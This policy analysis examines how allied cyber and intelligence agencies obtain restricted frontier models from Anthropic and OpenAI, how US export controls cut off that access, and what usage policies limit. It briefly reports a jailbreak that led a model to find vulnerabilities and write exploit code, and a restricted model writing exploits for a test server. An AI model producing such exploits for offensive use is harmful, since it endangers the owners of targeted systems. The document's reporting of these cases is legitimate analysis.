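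By 22 June OpenAI had established Trusted Access for Cyber partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), published on 8 July, added Poland and the Netherlands. Both lists omit Britain, but OpenAI said it had a "growing and trusted partnership" with Britain on cyber, testing and evaluation. AISI's work probably accounts for much of that partnership. The different wording could mean that Britain has no Trusted Access partnership, or that its dealings with OpenAI are too broad for that label.

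This evidence is not enough to assign a tier to any of the agencies. The table shows what is publicly known about each.

| Body | Anthropic's Mythos models | OpenAI's restricted tiers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, for testing | GPT-5.6 Sol with filters off, for testing |
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| ASD (Australia) | Access through Project Glasswing very likely | National partnership; agency and tier not named |
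| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Mythos Preview | National partnership; agency and tier not named |

The April briefings suggest that OpenAI wanted Five Eyes governments to have its most permissive model. ASD and the Canadian centre would also be natural candidates for GPT-5.5-Cyber because both have specialists who could use it to test government systems. However, OpenAI recommended the second tier for most defenders, and a government joining the programme might well start there.

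If ASD or the Canadian centre uses either restricted tier, it has a model that refuses fewer cyber requests than the public version. But a partnership with a country could also be a way to sign up its power companies, hospitals and banks. The security agency might then help choose the users without using the model itself.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach to biology. In June it expanded access to the GPT-Rosalind model for selected US government and allied partners working on public health and biodefence. OpenAI described this in a single sentence of its July post and did not name the allies, which could be civilian health agencies or military laboratories. It also did not say whether these partners get looser safeguards or just access to a model that others cannot use.

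### Newer models

On 9 June, a week after the Australian and Canadian governments joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which Epoch AI described as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. The larger change was that an agency moving from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 would get a less restricted version of a public model, Fable 5.

A US order soon interrupted access to Mythos 5, but AISI was testing the model by 25 July, after the controls had ended. AISI's access does not show that ASD or the Canadian centre also had access. Bradshaw's September statement makes it likely that ASD did, unless she meant only OpenAI's models or was speaking imprecisely.

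OpenAI reorganised its tiers in August under Daybreak, its wider cyber defence programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red provides specialised ones, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. Blue and Red roughly replace the second and third tiers, so any government that joined in June presumably had to choose between them or apply again.

Accounts differ on how far OpenAI has loosened the safeguards in Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that users get GPT-5.6 Sol "without its system-level cyber guardrails", but OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes "safeguards tailored to authorized defensive security work". OpenAI may replace the standard filters with narrower ones. OpenAI's description is the safer guide to whether any safeguards remain,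 especially because its help page says that other safeguards still apply to all Daybreak use.

By 3 September, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, including "defense organizations" and law enforcement bodies, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI did not name the defence organisations or their countries. It also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, starting in the United States, with plans to include partner countries within weeks. The money is for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities and local governments, so well-funded intelligence agencies are unlikely to receive it.

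Australia's defence department appears more reluctant than ASD to use such models. Its chief AI officer, Chris Crozier, told the September inquiry that the department was "very cautious" about AI tools located in foreign countries. He wanted the computing, applications and data all in Australia. Bradshaw said ASD's access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". Both positions are reasonable because the two organisations do different kinds of work. If the connection to an American service fails, an agency scanning software for flaws can resume later, but a commander cannot pause a military operation in the same way.

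By December 2026 Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, which it offers on Amazon's government cloud only to American public-sector defenders. Allied agencies could still get the model through Project Glasswing or another arrangement with Anthropic, but it is unclear whether any has. OpenAI had also released its Astra models. It had delayed the first of them in August because safety tests found that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical level. The strongest model that an allied agency had in June is now at least one generation behind, so the value of the agency's access depends on whether the developers keep supplying new models.

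### Can a defensive tool serve offensive work?

CSE and ASD both combine cyber defence with intelligence and offensive work. If a model found an unknown flaw in a common router, the defenders would want the manufacturer to fix it, but the intelligence and offensive teams might prefer to keep it secret and use it to enter foreign networks.

CSE regards close cooperation between these teams as a strength. In 2025 the Canadian centre identified a campaign of fraudulent messages against federal institutions, according to CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). Intelligence staff worked out which tools the attackers used, and CSE then disrupted the attackers' infrastructure. CSE also disabled a ransomware group's infrastructure and deleted much of the data the group had stolen. The first operation shows that information from the defensive centre can lead directly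 to action against a foreign target.

The two operations make it harder to assume that a tool given to the Canadian centre will be used only for defence. They are not evidence that CSE has used Mythos offensively, because both took place before Canada joined Project Glasswing.

Under Canadian law, CSE needs the defence minister's approval for any foreign cyber operation and must consult the foreign minister. The foreign minister must also consent if the operation aims to disrupt a foreign threat before it causes harm. These operations may not target Canadians or anyone in Canada. CSE had four ministerial authorisations for foreign cyber operations in the year to March 2026. The rules limit CSE's targets and purposes, but they do not stop it from using a flaw that an AI model found.

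The developers' safeguards are a second barrier, and their strength depends on the access tier. In OpenAI's demonstration, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refused to attack a live website but wrote an exploit for a test server. An intelligence agency could request the same exploit, test it in its own laboratory and later use it elsewhere without the model's help. Its requests would look like ordinary defensive research.

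OpenAI's rules set clearer limits than its filters do. According to the company's help page, Daybreak is for "authorized defensive cybersecurity work" and OpenAI's usage policies still apply. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes Daybreak Red as covering offensive tasks as well as advanced defensive ones, but in the security industry "offensive" often refers to simulated attacks that the target's owner has agreed to. OpenAI's own examples are authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing, none of which includes breaking into a foreign government's network.

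Project Glasswing also has a defensive purpose, and Anthropic wants its partners to disclose and fix the flaws they find. Anthropic did not say in its June announcement whether a government member may keep a flaw secret. GCHQ, CSE and ASD each have a process for deciding whether to report a flaw or retain it for intelligence use. Unless its agreement with Anthropic requires disclosure, each agency could apply that process to flaws that Mythos finds and decide for itself whether to report them, which would help defenders everywhere, or keep them for its own operations.

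The need for secrecy may be a more effective restraint. ASD reaches its frontier models through a connection to the United States, and OpenAI monitors the users of its most permissive models for misuse. An intelligence agency would be reluctant to reveal a target or describe a planned operation to a foreign company's service. It would have less reason to worry about asking a model to find flaws in widely used software, because defenders do that every day.

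Bradshaw has suggested hosting frontier models in Australia so that ASD depends less on the American connection. If ASD ran the models on its own closed network, it could also give a model details of a secret operation without revealing them to an American company.

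## Can the US government cut off an ally's access?

The US government can cut off an ally's access, at least when the model runs on the developer's computers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, and every foreign user lost both. Lawyers doubt the department had the power to do this, but Anthropic complied within hours, before any court could rule. The order did not name Claude Mythos Preview, the older model that Canada's cyber centre had just received.

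### From an objection to an order

Officials had already tried to limit the spread of Mythos without a legal order. In late April, Anthropic planned to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies and organisations, and members of the Trump administration told the company they disagreed, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The plan would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials were worried about security and a shortage of computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing new participants with the government.

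The objection delayed the expansion by a few weeks at most. On 2 June, after working with the government on the plan, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as the White House had opposed. It is unclear what changed officials' minds. Anthropic had no legal duty to consult them, but evidently valued their agreement.

The same day, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order was deliberately written to avoid a licensing system, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

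Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

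Even parts of the NSA, a US intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5, two people familiar with the matter told Defense One (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" named in an annex to his letter. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the public model, remained unavailable (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

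OpenAI announced that day that it had delayed the full launch of its own new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, and that a small group of partners would get a preview first. Wingrove and Metz reported that the US government had approved these partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, in a statement quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A power of approval would let Washington veto an allied agency's access. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step, and by August approved defenders could use GPT-5.6 Sol through its Daybreak programme.

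Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models or give them to foreign persons. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

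In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models, S&P Global (2026) reported. He had been asked how the government could make other developers cooperate with a voluntary scheme. There is no sign that Commerce had used those tools again on a frontier model by early December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since, and Commerce could restrict any of them with a new letter as quickly as it did in June.

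### How a letter to one company can require a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check whether their product is on it. The Biden administration added the weights of advanced AI models to the list in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration announced it would rescind that rule.

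BIS can bypass the list by sending one company a private "is informed" letter that specifies which transactions now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment usual for a new regulation, and the company must apply for a licence or stop the transactions. In Anthropic's case, the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter to change or withdraw it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

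Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

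These letters also need less agreement within the government than an ordinary licence decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that an "is informed" letter did not require their formal sign-off, and that this one had not gone through an interagency review. The State Department, which manages America's alliances, therefore had no formal say in a measure that cut off allied governments.

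Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

The second ground is a poor fit for an allied agency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter did not explain which military intelligence uses he had in mind. The regulation covers diversion as well as direct sales, so he might have argued that a model available in Canada or Britain could leak to China.

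The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, transferring it within a foreign country, or releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The letter made no exception for the Five Eyes countries.

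Lawyers call a release to a foreign person inside the United States a "deemed export". If Anthropic showed controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, for example, the law would treat this as an export to Canada. At a company with many foreign researchers, this rule can block some of the people who built a model from accessing it. It could also have prevented them from fixing the flaw that worried the government.

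According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the 26 June letter removed this problem for foreign employees of Anthropic and of the organisations in the annex. For the next four days, a Canadian citizen working for an American company in the annex could use Mythos 5, but Anthropic would still have needed a licence to give it to the Canadian government.

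### Is using a model over the internet an export?

The main legal doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its models. The user sends a prompt to a computer, usually in the United States, and gets an answer. The model's weights stay on that computer, and the user never sees them.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long treated this kind of service as outside its rules. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count as a release, so Commerce would have to show an actual release before it could control the access as a deemed export.

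Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of American technology and would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown published its analysis on 30 June.

Commerce could reply that using a model can reveal the technology inside it. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But a close parallel in the export rules favours Anthropic. Releasing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that the possibility of distillation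 likewise should not make access to a model a controlled release.

Another theory is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled "technology". The regulations define the term as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that this could include an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. The theory avoids the question of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. However, it would not easily justify blocking every answer, including those about cooking or tax. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, a claim the company disputed.

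Rozenshtein considered the government's legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The later *Harvard Law Review* essay deserves more weight because it examines the letter's text, in which Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

Anthropic objected to the order publicly but obeyed it. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A ruling could have settled the matter, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have made the case moot.

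These doubts give an ally little protection, because it would depend on an American company or customer to bring a case and would lose access to the model while the case went on.

### What could Canada's cyber centre use in June?

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is a useful test case because Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, publicly confirmed on 2 June that it had access to Mythos. BetaKit reported that the model was Mythos Preview. The table shows the centre's position on three dates.

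| Date | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Yes | Not yet released | Not yet released |
| 12 June, after the order | Probably | No | No |
| 30 June | Probably | No licence needed, but access not confirmed | Available again from 1 July |

From 9 to 12 June the centre could also have used Fable 5, like any other customer. Anthropic gave a small number of Project Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5 during those three days, but did not say whether Canada was among them.

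The order did not require Anthropic to switch off Mythos Preview. Lutnick named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic promised in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that access to all its other models would continue.

The NSA's experience gives some reason for doubt. A Defense One source said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions of Mythos under prior arrangements. But an editor at The Economist, citing a US official, wrote that the NSA's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, no longer had Mythos because their access had come through Glasswing. Canada's access also came through Glasswing. If Anthropic had already moved some partners from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, those partners could have lost the new model without getting the old one back.

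On 24 June, during the shutdown, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) listed Project Glasswing among the initiatives it was part of. This suggests that Canada was still a member, though the centre did not say which model it was using or mention any interruption. It probably kept Mythos Preview throughout, but the US government had stopped it from moving to the newer model.

Canada's access to Mythos 5 remained uncertain at first after the controls ended. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, that it had restored the model for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government to include its other domestic and international partners. An update the next day said that access to both models was "now restored", but did not specify for whom. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply a foreign partner, but it was still consulting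 Washington before doing so.

### Would an installed model be safer?

In June, Anthropic's customers had what Reddie describes as access to a capability without possession of the technology. An ally would be harder to cut off if it had the model weights on its own air-gapped machines, as Cohere allows its customers to do.

Getting the weights to an ally could be more difficult. Rozenshtein considers weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and sending them abroad is plainly an export. The US government would therefore have a much stronger legal case for blocking the delivery of a model than for blocking its use over the internet. But Washington would find it hard to take back a model once it had arrived, whereas its practical control over remote access is much stronger.

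The US government would still have some control over an installed model. The June letter applied to transfers between and within foreign countries, so similar terms could prevent a British ministry that had received a model from sharing it with Australia, or perhaps with another British agency. Continuing to use the model where it was already installed does not fit any of the four kinds of transfer. But each new version would be a new export, and a cyber model soon becomes much less useful without updates.

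An ally's exposure also depends on who operates the system. Under Google's standard terms, Gemini can run on an air-gapped site only if Google operates it. A US order could require Google to withhold updates or support, which might leave the ally with a working system that nobody was allowed to maintain. An ally with its own engineers would be less exposed, particularly if it used a model from Cohere or one with public weights. Reddie notes that exports of open-weight models have so far not been restricted because nobody can practically contain the models after publication.

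Most allied agencies cannot choose between the two arrangements for the strongest models. Anthropic has not publicly offered the weights of Mythos to any foreign government, and the Australian Signals Directorate relies on a connection to the United States for its frontier models. Software for switching models, which Britain is now paying for, would help an agency keep working after a shutdown but could not restore access to the lost model.

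### Consultation before a sale

Washington can also influence a foreign deal before the ally gets access. In a 2025 statement on security for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI promised to work closely with the US government. It said it was "proactively engaging" with American agencies, including those that oversee export controls, to make sure its international partnerships met high standards of security and compliance.

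OpenAI also said that nobody would get access to its models or information systems without its direct approval, and that it would assess the risks before each deployment of a new model. It warned that some advanced models might be too risky to deploy in certain places. A country that expected its own copy of the newest model might therefore not get one, even if US officials had no objection.

In the statement, OpenAI promised to consult, but it did not mention intelligence agencies or say that US officials must approve each partnership. Still, the launch of GPT-5.6 a year later shows that consultation may differ little from required approval in practice. The government made a request, OpenAI agreed, and customers outside the preview group had to wait. An ally gets less warning of such a request than of a formal control, and has no legal decision to challenge.

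Anthropic made similar commitments when the June controls ended. It promised to give "designated government partners" in the United States early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release, but Britain was not exempt from the controls.

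### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk is separate from the export controls. It keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon but does not apply to an allied government buying Claude for its own use.

Allied buyers could still feel its effects through their suppliers. A British or Australian defence company with Pentagon contracts has to keep Claude out of that work. If it sells similar software to its own government, it may prefer to leave Claude out of that too, to avoid maintaining two versions. American contractors that supply both the Pentagon and allied ministries have the same incentive. There is no public evidence of how often this has happened.

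The courts have not removed the problem. A California court rejected one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but an appeals court upheld the other in September, by two votes to one, under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

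An ally might share the appeals court's concern, since any developer that can update or restrict its model has some power over the customer. The Pentagon's designation treated Claude as too unreliable for American forces. But Commerce's export controls reflect almost the opposite fear, that Claude's newest versions are too dangerous to give to foreigners.

Some observers suspected that the export controls were a further punishment for Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, encouraged this suspicion by celebrating them as proof that he had been right to expel the company. OpenAI's delayed launch is evidence against it, because officials also limited the release of a model from a company on good terms with the Pentagon. However, they sent Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request.

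### Washington's reasons and the allies' replies

The administration acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said the technique made it possible to operate a "cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Kessler later said Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not because of a phone call.

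Anthropic gave a very different account. It said the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Many of the other models Anthropic tested could find the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier, which it said blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also reported that testers from the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

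Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. The government has published no comparable tests. Based on the public evidence, the jailbreak seems less serious than Sacks suggested, though officials may have had classified reasons for concern.

Even a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 would not fully explain why allied agencies had to lose access to Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately released Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of organisations it trusted, so the risk depended mostly on who they were. Commerce seems to have accepted this on 26 June, when it restored Mythos 5 to selected American users before allowing Fable 5 back. It did not restore access for America's closest intelligence partners at that point.

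Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave the most prominent allied response. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said on 14 June (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He added that it would be a mistake to learn nothing from the episode and fail to diversify, and he connected it to Canada's wider effort to depend less on trade with the United States. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called it a "massive wake-up call" in BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*. Cohere sells an alternative, so this message also served its commercial interests.

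The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory. After the controls ended, its spokesperson said it wanted more talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos and was using GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. An official from the United Arab Emirates asked for trusted partners to help design such controls instead of having them imposed. Neither the British nor the Australian government is known to have made a similar statement. Both depend heavily on American intelligence and technology, and may have preferred to raise the matter privately.

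Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the incident as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The facts mostly support him. The reported concern was a jailbreak, American customers lost the models too, and the controls lasted only 18 days. However, the order applied to foreigners on purpose, and the first users to get Mythos 5 back were American. An ally planning its cyber defences has to consider what the US government can do as well as what it intended this time.

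A clearer American process would reduce that risk. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, observes that the United States has no standard way to assess a frontier model's security risks and choose a proportionate response. Such a process could let officials suspend public access to a model while vetted allied agencies kept theirs.

The risk of losing access gives allies more reason to look for alternatives. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop their own technology, even if it is worse. That prospect may keep Washington from restricting access often, but it protects allies less in an emergency, when officials are most likely to restrict a model and an allied cyber agency is most likely to need it.

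## What limits apply when an allied agency uses these models?

An allied agency that uses a frontier model has to follow the developer's rules as well as its own country's laws. None of the four developers has a published rule against serving allied intelligence agencies, and OpenAI expressly leaves room for intelligence work and offensive military operations. Developers can enforce their rules fairly well on computers they control, but they may not see any of the model's use on an air-gapped network. Enforcement would then fall to the agency and the bodies that inspect it.

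### OpenAI's principles

OpenAI published its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* on 8 July 2026. OpenAI said in its announcement that the principles apply to both existing and new partnerships, so they should cover any Australian or Canadian agency that uses the company's cyber models.

OpenAI gives the United States a "distinctive role" as its home jurisdiction and expects to prioritise key American allies. It will also consider a country's democratic governance, its respect for human rights, the strength of its oversight and the risks of the proposed deployment. Britain, Canada and Australia should meet these criteria easily. OpenAI could still refuse a particular use, and it may suspend or end a partnership if a government's conduct keeps conflicting with the principles.

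OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance. It also will not support high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, without appropriate human judgment and accountability. It rules out using its models to commit war crimes or to evade the law or official oversight.

But the principles "do not categorically exclude" intelligence or offensive military operations. OpenAI argues that the distinction between offensive and defensive operations is a poor basis for a rule, because the same operation can count as either depending on its purpose and context. Targeting is also possible, subject to closer review. A person would have to decide what type of target the system may engage, where and for how long, but would not have to approve every action. A British unit could therefore ask to use an OpenAI model in the targeting tools that Palantir is developing with the armed forces.

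An agency's contract may permit much less than the principles do. Daybreak, for example, is only for defensive work, so an agency that joined through it would presumably need another agreement to use a model in an offensive operation.

OpenAI expects its decisions under the principles to build up a body of "case law", as in a common law system. Unlike courts, which publish their judgments, OpenAI promised only to share its precedents within the company, as far as secrecy allows, so an Australian agency could not look up how OpenAI had treated a similar British request.

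### Whose residents do the rules protect?

OpenAI's principles define domestic mass surveillance as mass surveillance "by a government of its own population or other people within its jurisdiction", so who is protected depends on which government is using the model. Under the principles, mass surveillance includes "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, and using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights.

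OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon protects a fixed group, U.S. persons and nationals. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, quotes a clause against intentional "domestic surveillance" of this group. The ban also covers tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed in March that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

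This contract does not bind a British agency, but OpenAI could reuse the wording in a British contract. The table shows who would be protected under that wording, under OpenAI's principles and under Anthropic's general policy.

| Person a British agency watches | OpenAI's principles | Pentagon clause, if copied | Anthropic's general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| British resident in Britain | No unauthorised or unconstrained surveillance | No specific protection | No tracking without consent |
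| Canadian visiting Britain | No unauthorised or unconstrained surveillance | No specific protection | No tracking without consent |
| Canadian in Canada | Domestic surveillance rule does not apply | No specific protection | No tracking without consent |
| American living in Britain | No unauthorised or unconstrained surveillance | Surveillance probably prohibited | No tracking without consent |

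Under OpenAI's principles, GCHQ could use a model to analyse a British suspect's messages if it had a warrant, but could not use one to monitor the whole population without legal limits. Bulk collection is harder to classify, but the principles probably allow it. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 authorises British intelligence agencies to collect some communications in bulk if a minister and a judicial commissioner approve the warrant, and the agencies would argue that the act's safeguards constrain this collection.

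If Parliament widened those powers, the principles might allow more surveillance too. OpenAI says its Pentagon contract guards against this by referring to the surveillance laws as they stood at the time of the agreement. The principles contain no similar safeguard.

Canadians in Canada get much less protection when a British agency uses the models. Surveillance of them counts as foreign for Britain, so the rule on domestic surveillance does not apply, however many people the agency watches. A lawyer might argue that a Canadian comes within British jurisdiction when GCHQ intercepts their messages on a cable in Britain, but OpenAI does not define "jurisdiction". OpenAI would have a better reason to object if Canadian officials had asked Britain to do the monitoring to avoid Canadian law, because its principles forbid using AI to evade legal constraints, but it could object only if it found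 out about the request.

### Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic's general policy is stricter. It prohibits tracking people without their consent, including through their communications or "analysis of previously collected data", and applies equally to citizens and foreigners. Under this rule, a signals intelligence agency could hardly use Claude for its main work. It could still use Claude for work such as budgeting or vehicle maintenance, because Anthropic does not exclude whole industries.

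To use Anthropic's models for intelligence work, an agency would need one of the usage policy exceptions that the company introduced in 2024. These allowed foreign intelligence work such as fighting human trafficking, detecting secret influence or sabotage operations, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to try to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. At first the exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the lower risk levels in Anthropic's safety policy.

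The Pentagon's suppliers later got broader terms, which by January 2026 covered offensive cyber operations. Anthropic is evidently willing to negotiate, at least with the US government.

In 2024 Anthropic made exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies", which it did not name. Its current policy lets it adapt the rules to an agency's mission and legal powers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately limit the potential harm. An allied agency could qualify, but none is publicly known to have an exception. Membership of Project Glasswing does not imply an exception, because the general policy already permits security testing with the system owner's permission. Canada's cyber centre can therefore use Mythos to look for flaws in federal software without one.

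If GCHQ asked for an exception for foreign intelligence, Anthropic would have to decide what "foreign" means, because Americans are foreigners to a British agency. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon partly because it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, so it would be odd for the company to let Britain do it. A British contract might need to protect Americans as well as British residents.

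### Cohere and Google

Cohere also has a general usage policy, last updated in November 2024, which prohibits activities related to the "production, sale, trafficking, or marketing of weapons". This rule does not mention choosing a target or firing a weapon, but another forbids uses that could reasonably be expected to cause death or injury. Taken literally, the weapons rule seems to conflict with Cohere's own work with two shipbuilders competing to sell submarines to Canada. Cohere may interpret the rule narrowly, or its defence contracts may override it.

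Cohere's surveillance rule covers only "illegal profiling or surveillance", so Canada's CSE could argue that it may use a Cohere model to analyse messages it has lawfully intercepted. Hacking a foreign network would be harder to justify, because Cohere's policy forbids attempts to gain unauthorised access to computer systems. The only stated exceptions are for research, though CSE's unpublished contract may contain others.

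An earlier version of Google's *AI Principles* ruled out weapons designed to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google dropped these prohibitions in February 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted Google executives as pointing to a global competition for leadership in AI. The current version of Google's *AI Principles* promises "appropriate human oversight" in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles*, which tracks changes to the document, recorded the same wording on 24 September 2026. A British agency could not tell from this wording whether Google would allow a particular operation.

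Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon is a better guide to what the company will accept. It allows "all lawful use" of Gemini, including in classified settings, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the contract as giving Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

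Britain could ask Google for similar terms. The Ministry of Defence signed its Google cloud contract seven months before the Pentagon deal, and there is no public evidence that the contract has changed since.

### Britain's rules for military AI

British forces must follow their own rules regardless of what a developer permits. The main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Before the ministry uses AI developed abroad, a Responsible AI Senior Officer or a delegate must be satisfied that it meets British policy. Each major part of the ministry has appointed one of these officers, according to UK Defence Journal.

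Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. An individual branch can approve a project with a minor ethical risk, but one with a severe or critical risk needs approval from the ministry's second most senior official or, in exceptional cases, from ministers. AI that contributes to the use of physical force gets special attention. If a system is causing severe harm, staff must stop using it until they can manage the risk.

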